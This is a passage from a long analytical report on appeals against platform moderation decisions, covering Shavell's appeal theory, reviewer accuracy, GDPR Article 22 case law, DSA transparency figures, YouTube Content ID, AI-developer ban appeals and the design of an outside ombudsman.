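Having two people review every account closure can leave wronged users worse off than having one, if both must agree to reverse it. If a third reviewer settles disagreements, the platform wrongly upholds fewer closures and wrongly reverses fewer than it would with one reviewer. Disagreements are uncommon, so the third reviews add only 133 to the total.

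These gains disappear if the second reader copies the first. One reader misses 15% of wrongful closures. Two independent readers miss only 2% if either can reverse a closure. But if the second reader copies the first in two thirds of the cases the first got wrong, they miss 11%. The platform should therefore hide each reader's answer from the other until both have finished.

### Shavell's theory of appeals

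*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes the economic case that allowing appeals may cost less than making every first decision more carefully. The losing party often knows something about whether the decision was wrong. If wronged people appeal more readily because they expect to win, the tribunal can concentrate on a small group of cases, many of them wrongly decided. The losing party's knowledge also explains why the loser, not the tribunal, decides which cases are appealed.

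Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, gives the condition in a few symbols. Let *R*c be what an appellant can expect to gain if the decision was wrong, *R*n the expected gain if it was right, and *c* the cost of appealing. Only wronged people appeal if

*R*c > *c* > *R*n

If appealing costs so little that everyone who lost will appeal, a fee can raise the cost until only people who were wronged do. If it costs so much that nobody will appeal, a subsidy can lower the cost.

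Accurate review encourages wronged users to appeal and discourages rule-breakers. Suppose an account is worth $20 to its owner, and filling in the form takes effort the owner values at $5. With the careful reviewers, a wronged owner can expect to gain $17 before counting that effort and a rule-breaker $1, so only the wronged owner appeals. If the reviewers reversed 24% of appeals at random, both could expect $4.80, and no fee or subsidy could get one to appeal without the other.

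This sorting works only in part on platforms. Wronged users on the invented platform are 7.5 times as likely to appeal as rule-breakers. Shavell would predict this difference, but most appeals still lack merit.

The stakes also vary too much for one cost to suit everybody. A rule-breaker whose account is worth $1,000 can expect to gain $50, and will appeal despite the $5 of effort. Someone who wrongly lost a post worth $3 can expect to gain only $2.55, and will not appeal. A fee high enough to deter the first person would exclude many more people like the second, and EU law requires internal appeals to be free. Many users also do not know whether they broke a rule, because the notice did not explain it. Shavell's original article discusses imperfect information and differences between litigants.

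Evidence from public agencies suggests that appeals can fail to single out wrong decisions at all. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite a study of veterans' claims in which unappealed cases contained errors about as often as cases overall. They point out that some people lack a lawyer or the money to appeal, and that detention affects whether immigrants appeal. Marcus and Engstrom (2026) argue that courts must improve the accuracy of the whole system, because procedural rights help only those able to use them.

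Another objection, from Edward Schwartz, is that the judges in Shavell's model ignore what the appeal itself reveals. If only wronged people appealed, a judge could reverse every decision without reading the case. Rule-breakers would then start appealing too, so an appeal would no longer be a sign that someone had been wronged. Shavell replied that judges would consider it improper to cite the appeal itself as a reason for reversing. Software can be programmed to count the filing in the user's favor, but a platform that grants appeals automatically, partly on that basis, has to keep checking whether rule-breakers have learned to take advantage of it.

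Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the prospect of an appeal makes adjudicators decide more carefully in the first place. A classifier does not respond to that incentive, so appeals can improve its initial decisions only if reversals count against the platform's engineers and managers or if staff use reversals to correct the model.

### When a second tier earns its cost

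Careful reviewers leave 9,000 wronged people refused each month and deferential ones leave 36,000. Suppose half of the wronged people appeal again, as do a tenth of those whom the reviewers rightly refused. Specialists spend 15 minutes on each case and are as accurate as the careful reviewers. At the US average wage of $20.44 an hour, the second tier has these results:

| First tier | Second appeals | Share with merit | Specialists | Errors corrected | Wages per correction |
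|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 22,740 | 20% | 56 | 3,825 | $52 |
| Deferential | 37,008 | 49% | 91 | 15,300 | $21 |

The second tier is better value when the first tier is bad, but improving the first tier may be better still. If giving the deferential reviewers six minutes instead of three made them careful, the platform would need 123 more reviewers and would correct 27,000 more errors, at $16 per correction. Users would also get their accounts back sooner. But careful reviewers would restore 7,680 extra violations, compared with about 950 for the specialists, so the second tier may be better for dangerous content.

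More generally, let *q* be the share of second appeals with merit, *s* the chance that a specialist reverses a wrongful action, *f* the chance that a specialist reverses a correct one and *c*2 the cost of the review. With *C*w and *C*v again standing for the harm of leaving a wrongful action in place and of restoring a violation, the tier is worth having when

*qsC*w − (1 − *q*)*fC*v > *c*2

A specialist review in the example costs about $8.70 in wages. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, a second tier is worth its cost when a wrongful restriction does more than $68 of harm, assuming the first reviewers are careful. If they are deferential, the threshold is $22. Wrongly demoting a joke does less than $22 of harm, while wrongly closing a shop may do more than $68 within a day.

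Specialists may do worse than the example assumes, because the first reviewer has already misjudged the case of every wronged person who reaches them. If specialists reversed only 40% of those wrongful actions after a careful first tier, the harm would have to exceed $223.

A platform can also let specialists choose which cases to hear in full. Using a simple model, Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, concludes that there should be no appeal when the chance of success is very low, a first look to decide whether to hear the appeal when it is moderate, and a direct appeal when it is high. Suppose that, after a careful first tier, specialists spent two minutes screening each case and selected 80% of those with merit and 25% of the rest. The platform would need 28 specialists instead of 56 and would correct 3,060 errors instead of 3,825, at a cost of $32 per correction.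 The screening would turn away 900 wronged people, which is easier to justify for deleted posts than for closed accounts.

### Checking the reviewers: the veterans' appeals study

A platform might expect expert checks on its reviewers' work to improve their decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over benefits, tried such checks for nearly 15 years. Its staff attorneys examined a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct it before the Board issued the decision.

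Because the selection was random, researchers could compare the checked decisions with the rest. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the Board. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the result.

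The researchers blame the programme's conflicting purposes. It was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, and every error it found lowered that rate. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that the Board claimed to be 91–95% accurate. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had judged free of error, the court sent back nearly three quarters. This suggests that the attorneys applied a far more lenient standard than the court, but it does not show that three quarters of all the approved decisions were wrong, because veterans did not appeal at random.

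The Board has since continued to check random samples and monitor court outcomes. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the Board still had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors.

The study tested one form of checking, so it does not show that all checks are useless. But platforms can easily copy the Board's mistake. If a team's bonus depends on its measured accuracy, and the same managers decide what counts as an error, the figure will tend to rise even if decisions do not improve. Counting agreement with the software as accuracy would be worse, because it would reward automation bias.

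A better test uses cases with known answers. Independent experts could select 200 wrongful actions and 200 correct ones, and the platform would add them, unmarked, to the normal queue. Careful reviewers would reverse about 170 of the wrongful actions, give or take 5, and deferential ones about 80, give or take 7. Reviewing all 400 cases would take 20 hours at three minutes each. The test is also fairer than a target for reversals, which reviewers could meet by reversing actions at random.

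### The legal test of human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Closing a seller's shop or locking a driver out of a platform is significant enough, but deleting one joke probably is not. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

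European data protection authorities do not accept that an employer or platform can avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". As Green recounts, their joint working party wanted human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside the article. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the result, and must consider all the relevant information.

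Dutch court cases involving the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested how far the article applies. The first judgments, in 2021, depended largely on whether the companies' automated systems affected drivers significantly enough for the article to apply (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the drivers' appeals on 4 April 2023. One group had lost access to the Uber app after Uber accused them of fraud. They lost significant income and had no personal contact over the decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. WageIndicator also reports that the Ola case concerned the company's "fraud probability score", its earning profiles and how it allocated rides.

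Uber argued that people had been involved in its decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found on the facts that their reviews were only a symbolic act, and refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. The court treated the deactivations, fraud scores, ride allocation, pricing and driver ratings as automated decisions. A platform that relies on human involvement therefore needs evidence of it, such as a record of what the reviewer saw, how long they spent and what powers they had.

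In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still cover a ban approved by a moderator who almost always follows a classifier.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and allows such decisions more widely, with stricter limits where they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. People can still make their case, obtain human intervention and contest a significant decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That proposal concerns data protection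 law, so it would leave in place the Digital Services Act's separate ban on deciding complaints by software alone.

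## Reading a platform's appeal figures

Platforms reversed nearly 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, or 30%, according to the European Commission. Outsiders can rarely watch reviewers at work, so they must judge internal appeals mainly from totals like these. Stieffatre (2026), in *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, says the total supports the Commission's reply to US critics who call the law a censorship tool.

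The total shows that appeals restore many posts and accounts. Meta already let users appeal before the Act applied, though, so some of these reversals would have happened anyway. The total also doesn't show how often platforms make mistakes, because it covers only decisions that users appealed, and the platforms themselves ruled on those appeals.

### The newest figures by platform

An EU regulation has standardised transparency reports since July 2025, and platforms published the first reports in the common format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the complaint figures from those reports, which cover the second half of 2025.

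| Service | Complaints | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

Users won 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%, across all the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. This excludes Google Search, which did not disclose them. Including its complaints would put the overall rate somewhere between 28%, if none had succeeded, and 56%, if all had.

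The marketplaces reverse the most, but their first decisions are not necessarily the worst. A seller can often fix a listing or send a missing certificate, and the marketplace may then count the restored listing as a reversal even though the removal was correct at the time. On a social network, the user usually asks for the same post back.

YouTube's low reversal rate is equally hard to interpret. The company suspended people about 1.5 million times for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, over 90% of all such suspensions that Maynard counted. YouTube may receive unusually many unfounded appeals. But it also decides which appeals are unfounded, so overly strict review would produce both a low reversal rate and many suspensions.

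Comparing periods is risky too, because what a platform counts can change. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it removed about 112 million items, 93.8% of them without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The later total includes comments for the first time, as well as advertisements and shop listings, so the increase does not necessarily mean that moderation became four times as strict. The larger total would also make the ratio of appeals to removals fall sharply, even if users were just as willing to appeal as before.

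Snapchat took a median of about one day to decide each of 465 EU appeals concerning hate speech and reinstated 11 accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A short median can result from instant rejections. If a platform rejected 60% of appeals within a minute and took ten days to decide each of the rest, its median would be under a minute.

Some reports also leave it unclear which appeals count toward the overturn rate. *Report Appeals*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, lists 161 appeals against decisions on users' reports. Automattic approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. The overturn rate here is zero whether or not the invalid appeals are included, but in other cases including them can change the rate a lot. If the invented platform granted all 60,000 of its appeals with merit and classed half of the others as invalid, it could report an overturn rate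 of 24% of appeals received or 38% of appeals decided.

The overturn rates of outside bodies need similar care. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* reports that over 7,000 of some 10,000 rulings by one such body were default decisions.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". On the invented platform, treating it as the error rate would overstate wrongful actions sixfold. Only 4% of the platform's actions are wrongful, but 24% of appeals would succeed under flawless review because wronged users are much more likely to appeal. The Act also requires platforms to report the error rate of their automated systems separately. According to Maynard, the common template has a separate table for this, covering accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's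 removals that were right, and recall is the share of violations it caught.

Review quality also affects the overturn rate. The next table compares four versions of the invented platform, all with the same appeal rates. The careful and deferential reviewers are the same as in the last section. Generous reviewers, who give users the benefit of the doubt, reverse 95% of wrongful actions and 18% of correct ones.

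| Wrongful actions and reviewers | Overturn rate | Unappealed actions that were wrongful | Refusals that were mistaken | Reversals that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% wrongful, careful | 11% | 0.9% | 1% | 44% |
| 4% wrongful, deferential | 10% | 3.5% | 16% | 7% |
| 8% wrongful, careful | 37% | 7.0% | 9% | 8% |
| 4% wrongful, generous | 36% | 3.5% | 2% | 38% |

An overturn rate of 10% or 11% can therefore result from accurate software or from reviewers who mostly approve its decisions, and a rate of 36% or 37% from poor first decisions or lenient review. Only the last three columns distinguish these platforms, and a platform can fill them in only by having experts recheck samples of its decisions.

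The 44% in the first row is high because 198,000 of the 213,000 appeals concern correct actions when the software is very accurate. Careful reviewers wrongly reverse one in twenty correct actions, so they restore 9,900 rule-breakers along with 12,750 wronged users. Counting every reversal as a software error would therefore overcount accurate software's errors among appealed actions, and it would still miss the errors that nobody appealed.

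Meta's figures show the gap between the two rates. About one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was wrong in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In the second half of 2025, Meta reversed its decision in 36% of EU complaints. If the two figures covered the same decisions and the reviewers made no mistakes, wrongly restricted users would have been about five times as likely to appeal as correctly restricted users. But the comparison is rough, because the first figure is worldwide and covers removed content, while EU complaints can also concern accounts and rejected reports.

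TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. The company reports that its automated decisions are 97.6% accurate, which would mean about 2.5 million wrongful automated removals in the second half of 2025. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal. The extra reversals may involve account bans, reduced visibility and other decisions that the removal total leaves out. If they do not, TikTok's accuracy check was too lenient, or its appeal reviewers restored millions of posts that had broken the rules. A breakdown of reversals by type of decision would help show which explanation is right.

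### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

A platform can limit an expert recheck to a random sample of the actions that nobody contested. The number of cases it needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. If *p* is the expected share of wrongful actions and *d* is the acceptable margin of error, the sample size for 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

On the invented platform, about 3.5% of unappealed actions are wrongful. To measure that rate to within half a percentage point, the platform would need to review a sample of about 5,200 cases. At three minutes each, this would take 260 hours, a little more than two reviewers work in a month. A platform ten times as large would need a sample of almost the same size, because precision depends far more on the number of cases sampled than on their share of all actions.

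A much smaller audit is enough if a regulator only wants to know whether an overturn rate of about 10% reflects accurate software or deferential reviewers. Among 1,000 unappealed actions, experts would find about 9 (±3) wrongful ones if the software is accurate and about 35 (±6) if the reviewers are deferential. Rechecking 400 refused appeals would separate the two cases even more clearly, since experts would find about 5 mistaken refusals in the first and about 64 in the second. But this second check is a poor guide to the software's overall error rate, so a platform should do both.

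Separate results for each language or rule require reviewing more cases. To measure the rate of wrongful removals in each of 20 languages to within half a percentage point, the hypothetical platform would need about 104,000 cases and 43 full-time reviewers. With a margin of two points, it would need only about 325 cases per language. That sample would be too small to distinguish 3% from 4%, but large enough to identify a language in which a tenth of removals were wrongful.

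When errors are rare, the auditors' own mistakes can distort the result badly. Suppose they recognise 95% of wrongful actions but also mislabel 2% of correct ones. They would report that 5.2% of unappealed actions were wrongful when the true share was 3.5%. If the platform knows how often its auditors err, it can correct for this:

true share = (reported share − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Here *s* is the share of wrongful actions the auditors recognise, and *f* is the share of correct actions they mislabel. With two labellers and a third to settle disagreements, the reported share falls to 3.6% if their mistakes are independent.

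Meta uses a version of this method. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff relabel samples of the content the company has acted on, whether or not anyone appealed. Two people may label each item, with a third breaking ties. Meta reports the result, which it calls precision, as a range with 95% confidence. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). For the third quarter of 2025, the published figures were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram.

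This is much better evidence about Meta's first decisions than any overturn rate, but Meta's own staff do the labelling, according to Meta's interpretation of its rules. The measure also leaves out a minority of enforcement actions. A worldwide average cannot show whether software does worse than people, or whether users of one language suffer most of the mistakes.

Changes in labelling can move such figures even when moderation stays the same. Meta said that a rise in its 2025 estimates of prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, was largely due to better reviewer training and workflows. Meta also reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is using AI to help measure prevalence. If it also used AI to measure precision, a model might approve wrongful removals made by a similar model, and those errors would not appear in the statistics.

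A quarterly average can hide a brief spike in false positives. Meta reports that a bug caused the number of false positives to more than double for a very brief period in late 2025. If false positives doubled for three days and then returned to normal, their total for the quarter would rise by only about 3%, and precision would fall from 90% to 89.7%.

Meta also stresses that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Most of that content was never in danger of removal, and a rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. The figure measures the risk to an average post. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the system that took down their video.

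An outside auditor could relabel part of a platform's sample at modest cost. The Act already requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. KPMG compared these audits and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions. It named internal complaint handling under Article 20 among the main problem areas. Researchers can also check a platform's figures against a public database, where platforms file a statement of reasons for each decision. The European Commission says the database now uses the same content categories as the transparency reports. The shared categories make it easier to spot decisions missing from a platform's totals, but they cannot show whether any of those decisions was right.

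### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube has run Content ID since 2007. The system compares each upload with recordings that rights holders supply and makes a claim on the video when it finds a match. The rights holder can block the video or take its advertising revenue. According to Google's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim usually affects only the video, unlike a copyright strike, which counts against the channel.

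An uploader who objects can file a dispute, which goes to the rights holder. If the rights holder rejects it, the uploader can appeal to the same rights holder. A rights holder who still objects must send a legal removal request, which takes the video down and can give the uploader a strike. The uploader can reply with a counter-notification, a legal statement that the removal was a mistake. YouTube then restores the video unless the rights holder goes to court.

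The latest counts come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Stage | Who decides | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mostly software, under the rights holder's settings | 2,502,941,368 claims |
| Dispute | The rights holder | 12,840,608 disputes, of which uploaders won 67.42% |
| Appeal | The rights holder again | Uploaders won 75% |
| Removal request and counter-notification | A court, if the rights holder sues | 10,698 claims reached the end, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit |

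YouTube users won under 10% of their EU complaints but two thirds of their Content ID disputes. The rules for winning explain part of the difference. According to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, an uploader wins a dispute when the rights holder either releases the claim or does not respond in time, so some of these wins may be cases that nobody examined. The losses are no more reliable, because the party that made the claim also rejected the dispute.

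Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of the 2.5 billion claims. The rate could be this low because nearly all the claims were right, or because many uploaders put up with wrongful ones. Uploaders overturned about 8.7 million claims through disputes, or 0.35% of the total. If all of those claims were wrongful and 15% of wronged uploaders disputed and won, there were about 58 million wrongful claims, or 2.3%. If only 5% did, there were about 173 million, or 6.9%. The actual share cannot be worked out from the published figures, so the number of wrongful claims is unknown.

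Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a claim. Rights holders chose to earn money from over 90% of claimed videos in 2025 rather than block them, so a hobbyist who never expected revenue may see no reason to object. EFF, a US digital rights group, argues that creators find the process confusing and fear losing their channels if they use it. The last step, a counter notification, is more daunting. Google's *Submit a copyright counter notification* tells uploaders that the claimant will receive a copy, which can reveal personal information, and that misuse can end their account.

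About 4.2 million disputes failed in 2025, and only one claim reached the final stage for every 390 failed disputes. Some of the other uploaders won on appeal, some probably realised they were wrong, and some gave up. At the final stage, rights holders declined to sue in more than 99% of cases. Their claims may have been weak, but suing over one video also costs far more than most videos are worth.

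A copyright claim can be wrong even when the software identifies the recording correctly. The song may appear for ten seconds in a review that can legally quote it, or in a video whose maker bought a licence. An audit of Content ID would therefore need to check whether the recording matches and whether the rights holder was entitled to claim the video.

Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public webform, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. YouTube judged that more than 6% of webform requests were probably false claims of ownership, so a higher error rate may explain part of the gap. Uploaders also have more reason to contest a removal, because it harms them more than losing a share of advertising revenue.

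Comparing software with people raises a similar problem. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of claims rights holders made by hand that year and 0.54% of automated ones. People may be less accurate than the software, but they probably also handle harder cases, such as short or altered clips the software missed.

Counting rules also affect these figures. Google counts a claim that becomes a removal request as two actions, and one video can receive several claims. Uploaders can also dispute a claim long after it was made. For its report on the second half of 2023, Google therefore tracked the claims for another three months before counting disputes.

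Dividing a period's reversals by the appeals filed in that period can be badly misleading during a backlog. In the invented platform's surge month, users file 756,000 appeals and the reviewers decide 297,600. If 24% of the decided appeals succeed, the platform reverses about 71,000 decisions, or 9% of the appeals filed. Most of the appeals are still waiting, but the 9% figure would make the platform seem to have become far stricter.

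### Account bans at an AI developer

AI developers also ban users and hear their appeals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes its totals every six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) has the newest figures, and its *Platform Security* (2025) has the oldest. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's appeal figures for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
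|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient, or the kinds of accounts it bans may have changed. Anthropic says it bans people for breaking its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, or violating its terms of service. A traveller who logged in from the wrong country may have a much stronger appeal than someone who tried to build malware, but the totals do not separate these cases.

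A platform's appeal rate can stay steady even if its bans become less accurate. Users appealed 3.6% of bans in the second half of 2025 and 3.5% in the first half of 2026, while reversals rose from 0.12 to 0.37 per hundred bans. Even if every extra reversal corrected a new kind of mistake, this would have added only 0.25 appeals per hundred bans, which a small drop in other users' willingness to appeal could easily hide.

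Most banned accounts produce no appeal. Many of these may belong to people who open accounts in bulk and just open another, so a low appeal rate cannot show that the remaining users deserved their bans. People must also log in to the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, so anyone who has lost access cannot use it. An audit of unappealed bans, separated by reason, would show whether the accuracy of the company's bans changed in 2026.

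### What an appeal report should contain

- The number of actions by penalty, and how many of them software took alone, with a note of any change in what the platform counts. Otherwise, readers may mistake the addition of comments for a surge in removals.
- Appeals filed, classed as invalid, decided and still open, all for actions taken in the same period. This prevents a backlog from looking like strict review.
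- Separate counts of full reversals, partial reversals and reversals after the user fixed the problem, so that a corrected listing does not count as a mistaken removal.
- The error rate in a random sample of unappealed actions, with the sample size and margin of error. This keeps readers from treating the overturn rate, or silence, as a measure of accuracy.
- The share of mistakes in samples of refused and granted appeals, which tells accurate software apart from deferential reviewers, and poor software from generous ones.
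- How many appeals a person decided, and how many ended because one side did not respond. Readers will otherwise assume that somebody examined every case.
- The median waiting time and the time within which the platform decided 90% of appeals, because instant rejections can make a slow system look fast.
- Results by language, rule and penalty, and for the worst week as well as the whole period, since a good average can conceal a bug or a language in which the software often fails.

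## Choosing and funding an outside body

Even with careful reviewers, the hypothetical platform would wrongly refuse 9,000 appeals a month. An audit can count those mistakes, but it doesn't restore anyone's account. The people refused need an outside body to review their cases. Whoever sets up that body must decide who appoints its reviewers, which cases they can hear, what they can order, and who pays them. The best high-volume comparison comes from finance, where one British body resolves over 200,000 disputes a year.

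### The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service

Parliament created the Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) under a 2000 law to resolve complaints about banks, insurers and other financial firms without going to court. A complaint can pass through three tiers. The customer first complains to the firm, which usually has eight weeks to answer. A customer who is dissatisfied with the answer can go to the FOS for free, where an investigator looks at both sides' evidence and proposes an outcome. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still sue.

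The uphold rate below (the share of complaints decided in the consumer's favour) comes from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The other figures come from its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026).

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 305,918 | 214,872 |
| Cases resolved | 227,445 | 224,261 |
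| Cases open at the end of the year | 163,393 | 157,990 |
| Uphold rate | 34% | 30% |
| Resolved within three months | 42% | 46% |
| Employees (full-time equivalent) | 2,344 | 2,491 |
| Contractors | 544 | 642 |
| Total operating costs | £245.1 million | £269.4 million |
| Standard case fee | £650 | £650 |
| Cost per case, without one-off projects | £1,029 | £1,174 |

The FOS resolved 77% of cases within six months in 2025/26. Its annual report gives both 72% and 83% for the year before, so whether this was an improvement is unclear. The waiting times exclude complaints about commission on car loans, many of which were delayed by unresolved legal questions. In the latest quarter, April to June 2026, the FOS closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation and upheld 26%, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter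 2026/27*.

At £1,174 a case and a 30% uphold rate, the FOS spends about £3,900 for each complaint it upholds. That is reasonable when the dispute is over a lost pension or the closure of a shop, but too much when it is over a deleted joke.

### Who appoints the reviewers

A platform that appoints its own outside reviewers can start without a new law and choose people who understand its systems. But reviewers who want another term have a reason not to annoy the company. A government can give reviewers legal powers that no company would grant, but the reviewers may have to rule on posts that criticise the ministers who chose them.

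The FOS puts several steps between the firms and the people who decide cases. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the firms, appoints the board, with the Treasury's approval for the chair. The board appoints the ombudsmen, and no director can serve more than ten years. A government bill introduced in May 2026 would let the Treasury appoint the chair itself. Treasury appointment may matter little for insurance disputes, but it would be a serious weakness in a body that rules on political speech.

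India's government appoints the three Grievance Appellate Committees that have heard users' appeals against social media companies and other online services since January 2023. Officials from the home affairs and IT ministries chair them, and the other members are retired civil servants and retired private-sector staff, according to *The Grievance Appellate Committee* by SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group. SFLC.in points out that the committees include no experts in law or human rights. India's IT rules require platforms to obey the committees' orders, so officials can decide whether a post that embarrasses their own government stays up. Outsiders have had trouble checking whether the committees favour the government. SFLC.in filed a right-to-information request and two appeals to find out how many cases the committees had received and what they had ordered.

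The government later published some totals. The Hans India's *Safe internet* reports that by January 2025 the committees had resolved 2,081 appeals, granting relief in 980 (47%), and were receiving over 300 appeals a month. That is very few for a country with hundreds of millions of social media users. People may not know about the committees, or may not trust them with a complaint about speech.

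For platforms, it seems safest to have reviewers appointed by a panel with no majority from government or industry, and to give each reviewer a single long term so that nobody has to seek reappointment.

### Which disputes qualify, and when

Platforms make 99% of their decisions in the EU under their own terms, so a body that hears only disputes about illegal content would miss nearly all of them. An outside body also has to decide which services to cover, because disputes over missing parcels and deleted posts call for different expertise. *Digital platform complaint handling*, a University of Technology Sydney study of options for an Australian scheme, covers only social media.

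An outside body's few reviewers are most useful in disputes where users lose the most, such as those over closed accounts, lost income and threats that a platform has ignored. If the body heard only these disputes, a platform could avoid outside review by demoting every post from an account instead of closing it. A short written procedure for minor penalties and a full one for severe penalties would prevent this, and would cost less than a full procedure for every dispute.

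Requiring users to appeal internally first saves a great deal of money. The invented platform's careful reviewers correct 51,000 errors a month at $1.74 in wages per appeal, and an outside body would cost hundreds of times as much. But the platform must not be able to block a user by never replying. In India, users can go to the Grievance Appellate Committee within 30 days of the platform's answer, or if the platform has not answered within 30 days. Courts may also insist that users appeal to the platform first. In March 2026 the Delhi High Court (2026) closed a group of petitions by sending the petitioners to the grievance officer and then to the committee, while leaving them free to take further legal action afterwards.

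A fixed waiting period suits a dispute over a bank charge better than one over a video about next week's election. A platform scheme could therefore let users skip the internal appeal, or shorten it to a day or two, when delay would make any remedy worthless.

### What the body can demand and order

To judge a case properly, an outside reviewer needs the removed item, the notice, the user's explanation, the rule and internal guidance in force that day, and any earlier violations that affected the penalty. Without the guidance, the reviewer cannot tell whether a decision was a mistake or followed the platform's policy. Platforms can reasonably object to handing over classifier settings or other people's private messages, but reviewers could inspect that material on the platform's own systems instead of receiving copies.

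A platform can make review impossible by withholding the files, so some bodies issue a default decision, ruling for the user when the platform does not supply them. This gives the platform a strong reason to cooperate, but it also reinstates users who did break the rules and does not show whether the platform's software was wrong. Where other users could come to harm, a daily fine until the files arrive would be better.

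Binding rulings guarantee that a user who wins an appeal gets a remedy. FOS decisions bind only the firm, and only if the customer accepts them, which helps correct the imbalance between a large company and one person. Platforms have a better argument against binding rulings than banks do, because a wrong ruling can force them to host a scammer or a stalker. Non-binding rulings, like those of the EU's Article 21 bodies, avoid that danger but let a platform ignore decisions it dislikes. A compromise is to make rulings binding in cases about closed accounts and withheld money, and to let a platform reject other rulings if it publishes its reasons by a deadline. The implementation rate, the share of rulings the platform carries out, would show whether it was abusing that freedom.

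### Investigating patterns

A body that only decides individual complaints can correct very few errors. Suppose 1% of the invented platform's refused appeals, about 1,900 a month, reach an outside body. Even if the user was right every time, the body would correct less than 0.5% of the platform's 400,000 monthly errors. If it noticed that 300 of the 1,900 cases came from one faulty classifier, it could correct far more errors by asking the platform to recheck everything the classifier had removed.

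The power to start an investigation without a complaint matters most for people who do not appeal. The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australian phone and internet companies, wants power to investigate systemic problems if its role expands to digital platforms. An ombudsman with this power could choose investigations to attract publicity, or neglect individual cases while it pursues them. The FOS leaves most of this work to regulators and made 34 formal referrals about firms' conduct in 2025/26. An ombudsman for platforms would need a similar regulator to refer problems to, and many countries do not have one.

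### One body or several

A single body can apply one standard and see every complaint about a faulty classifier. Its larger team also keeps waits shorter. But if it falls behind, users have no other body to appeal to, and if a government or an industry gains control of it, every dispute is affected.

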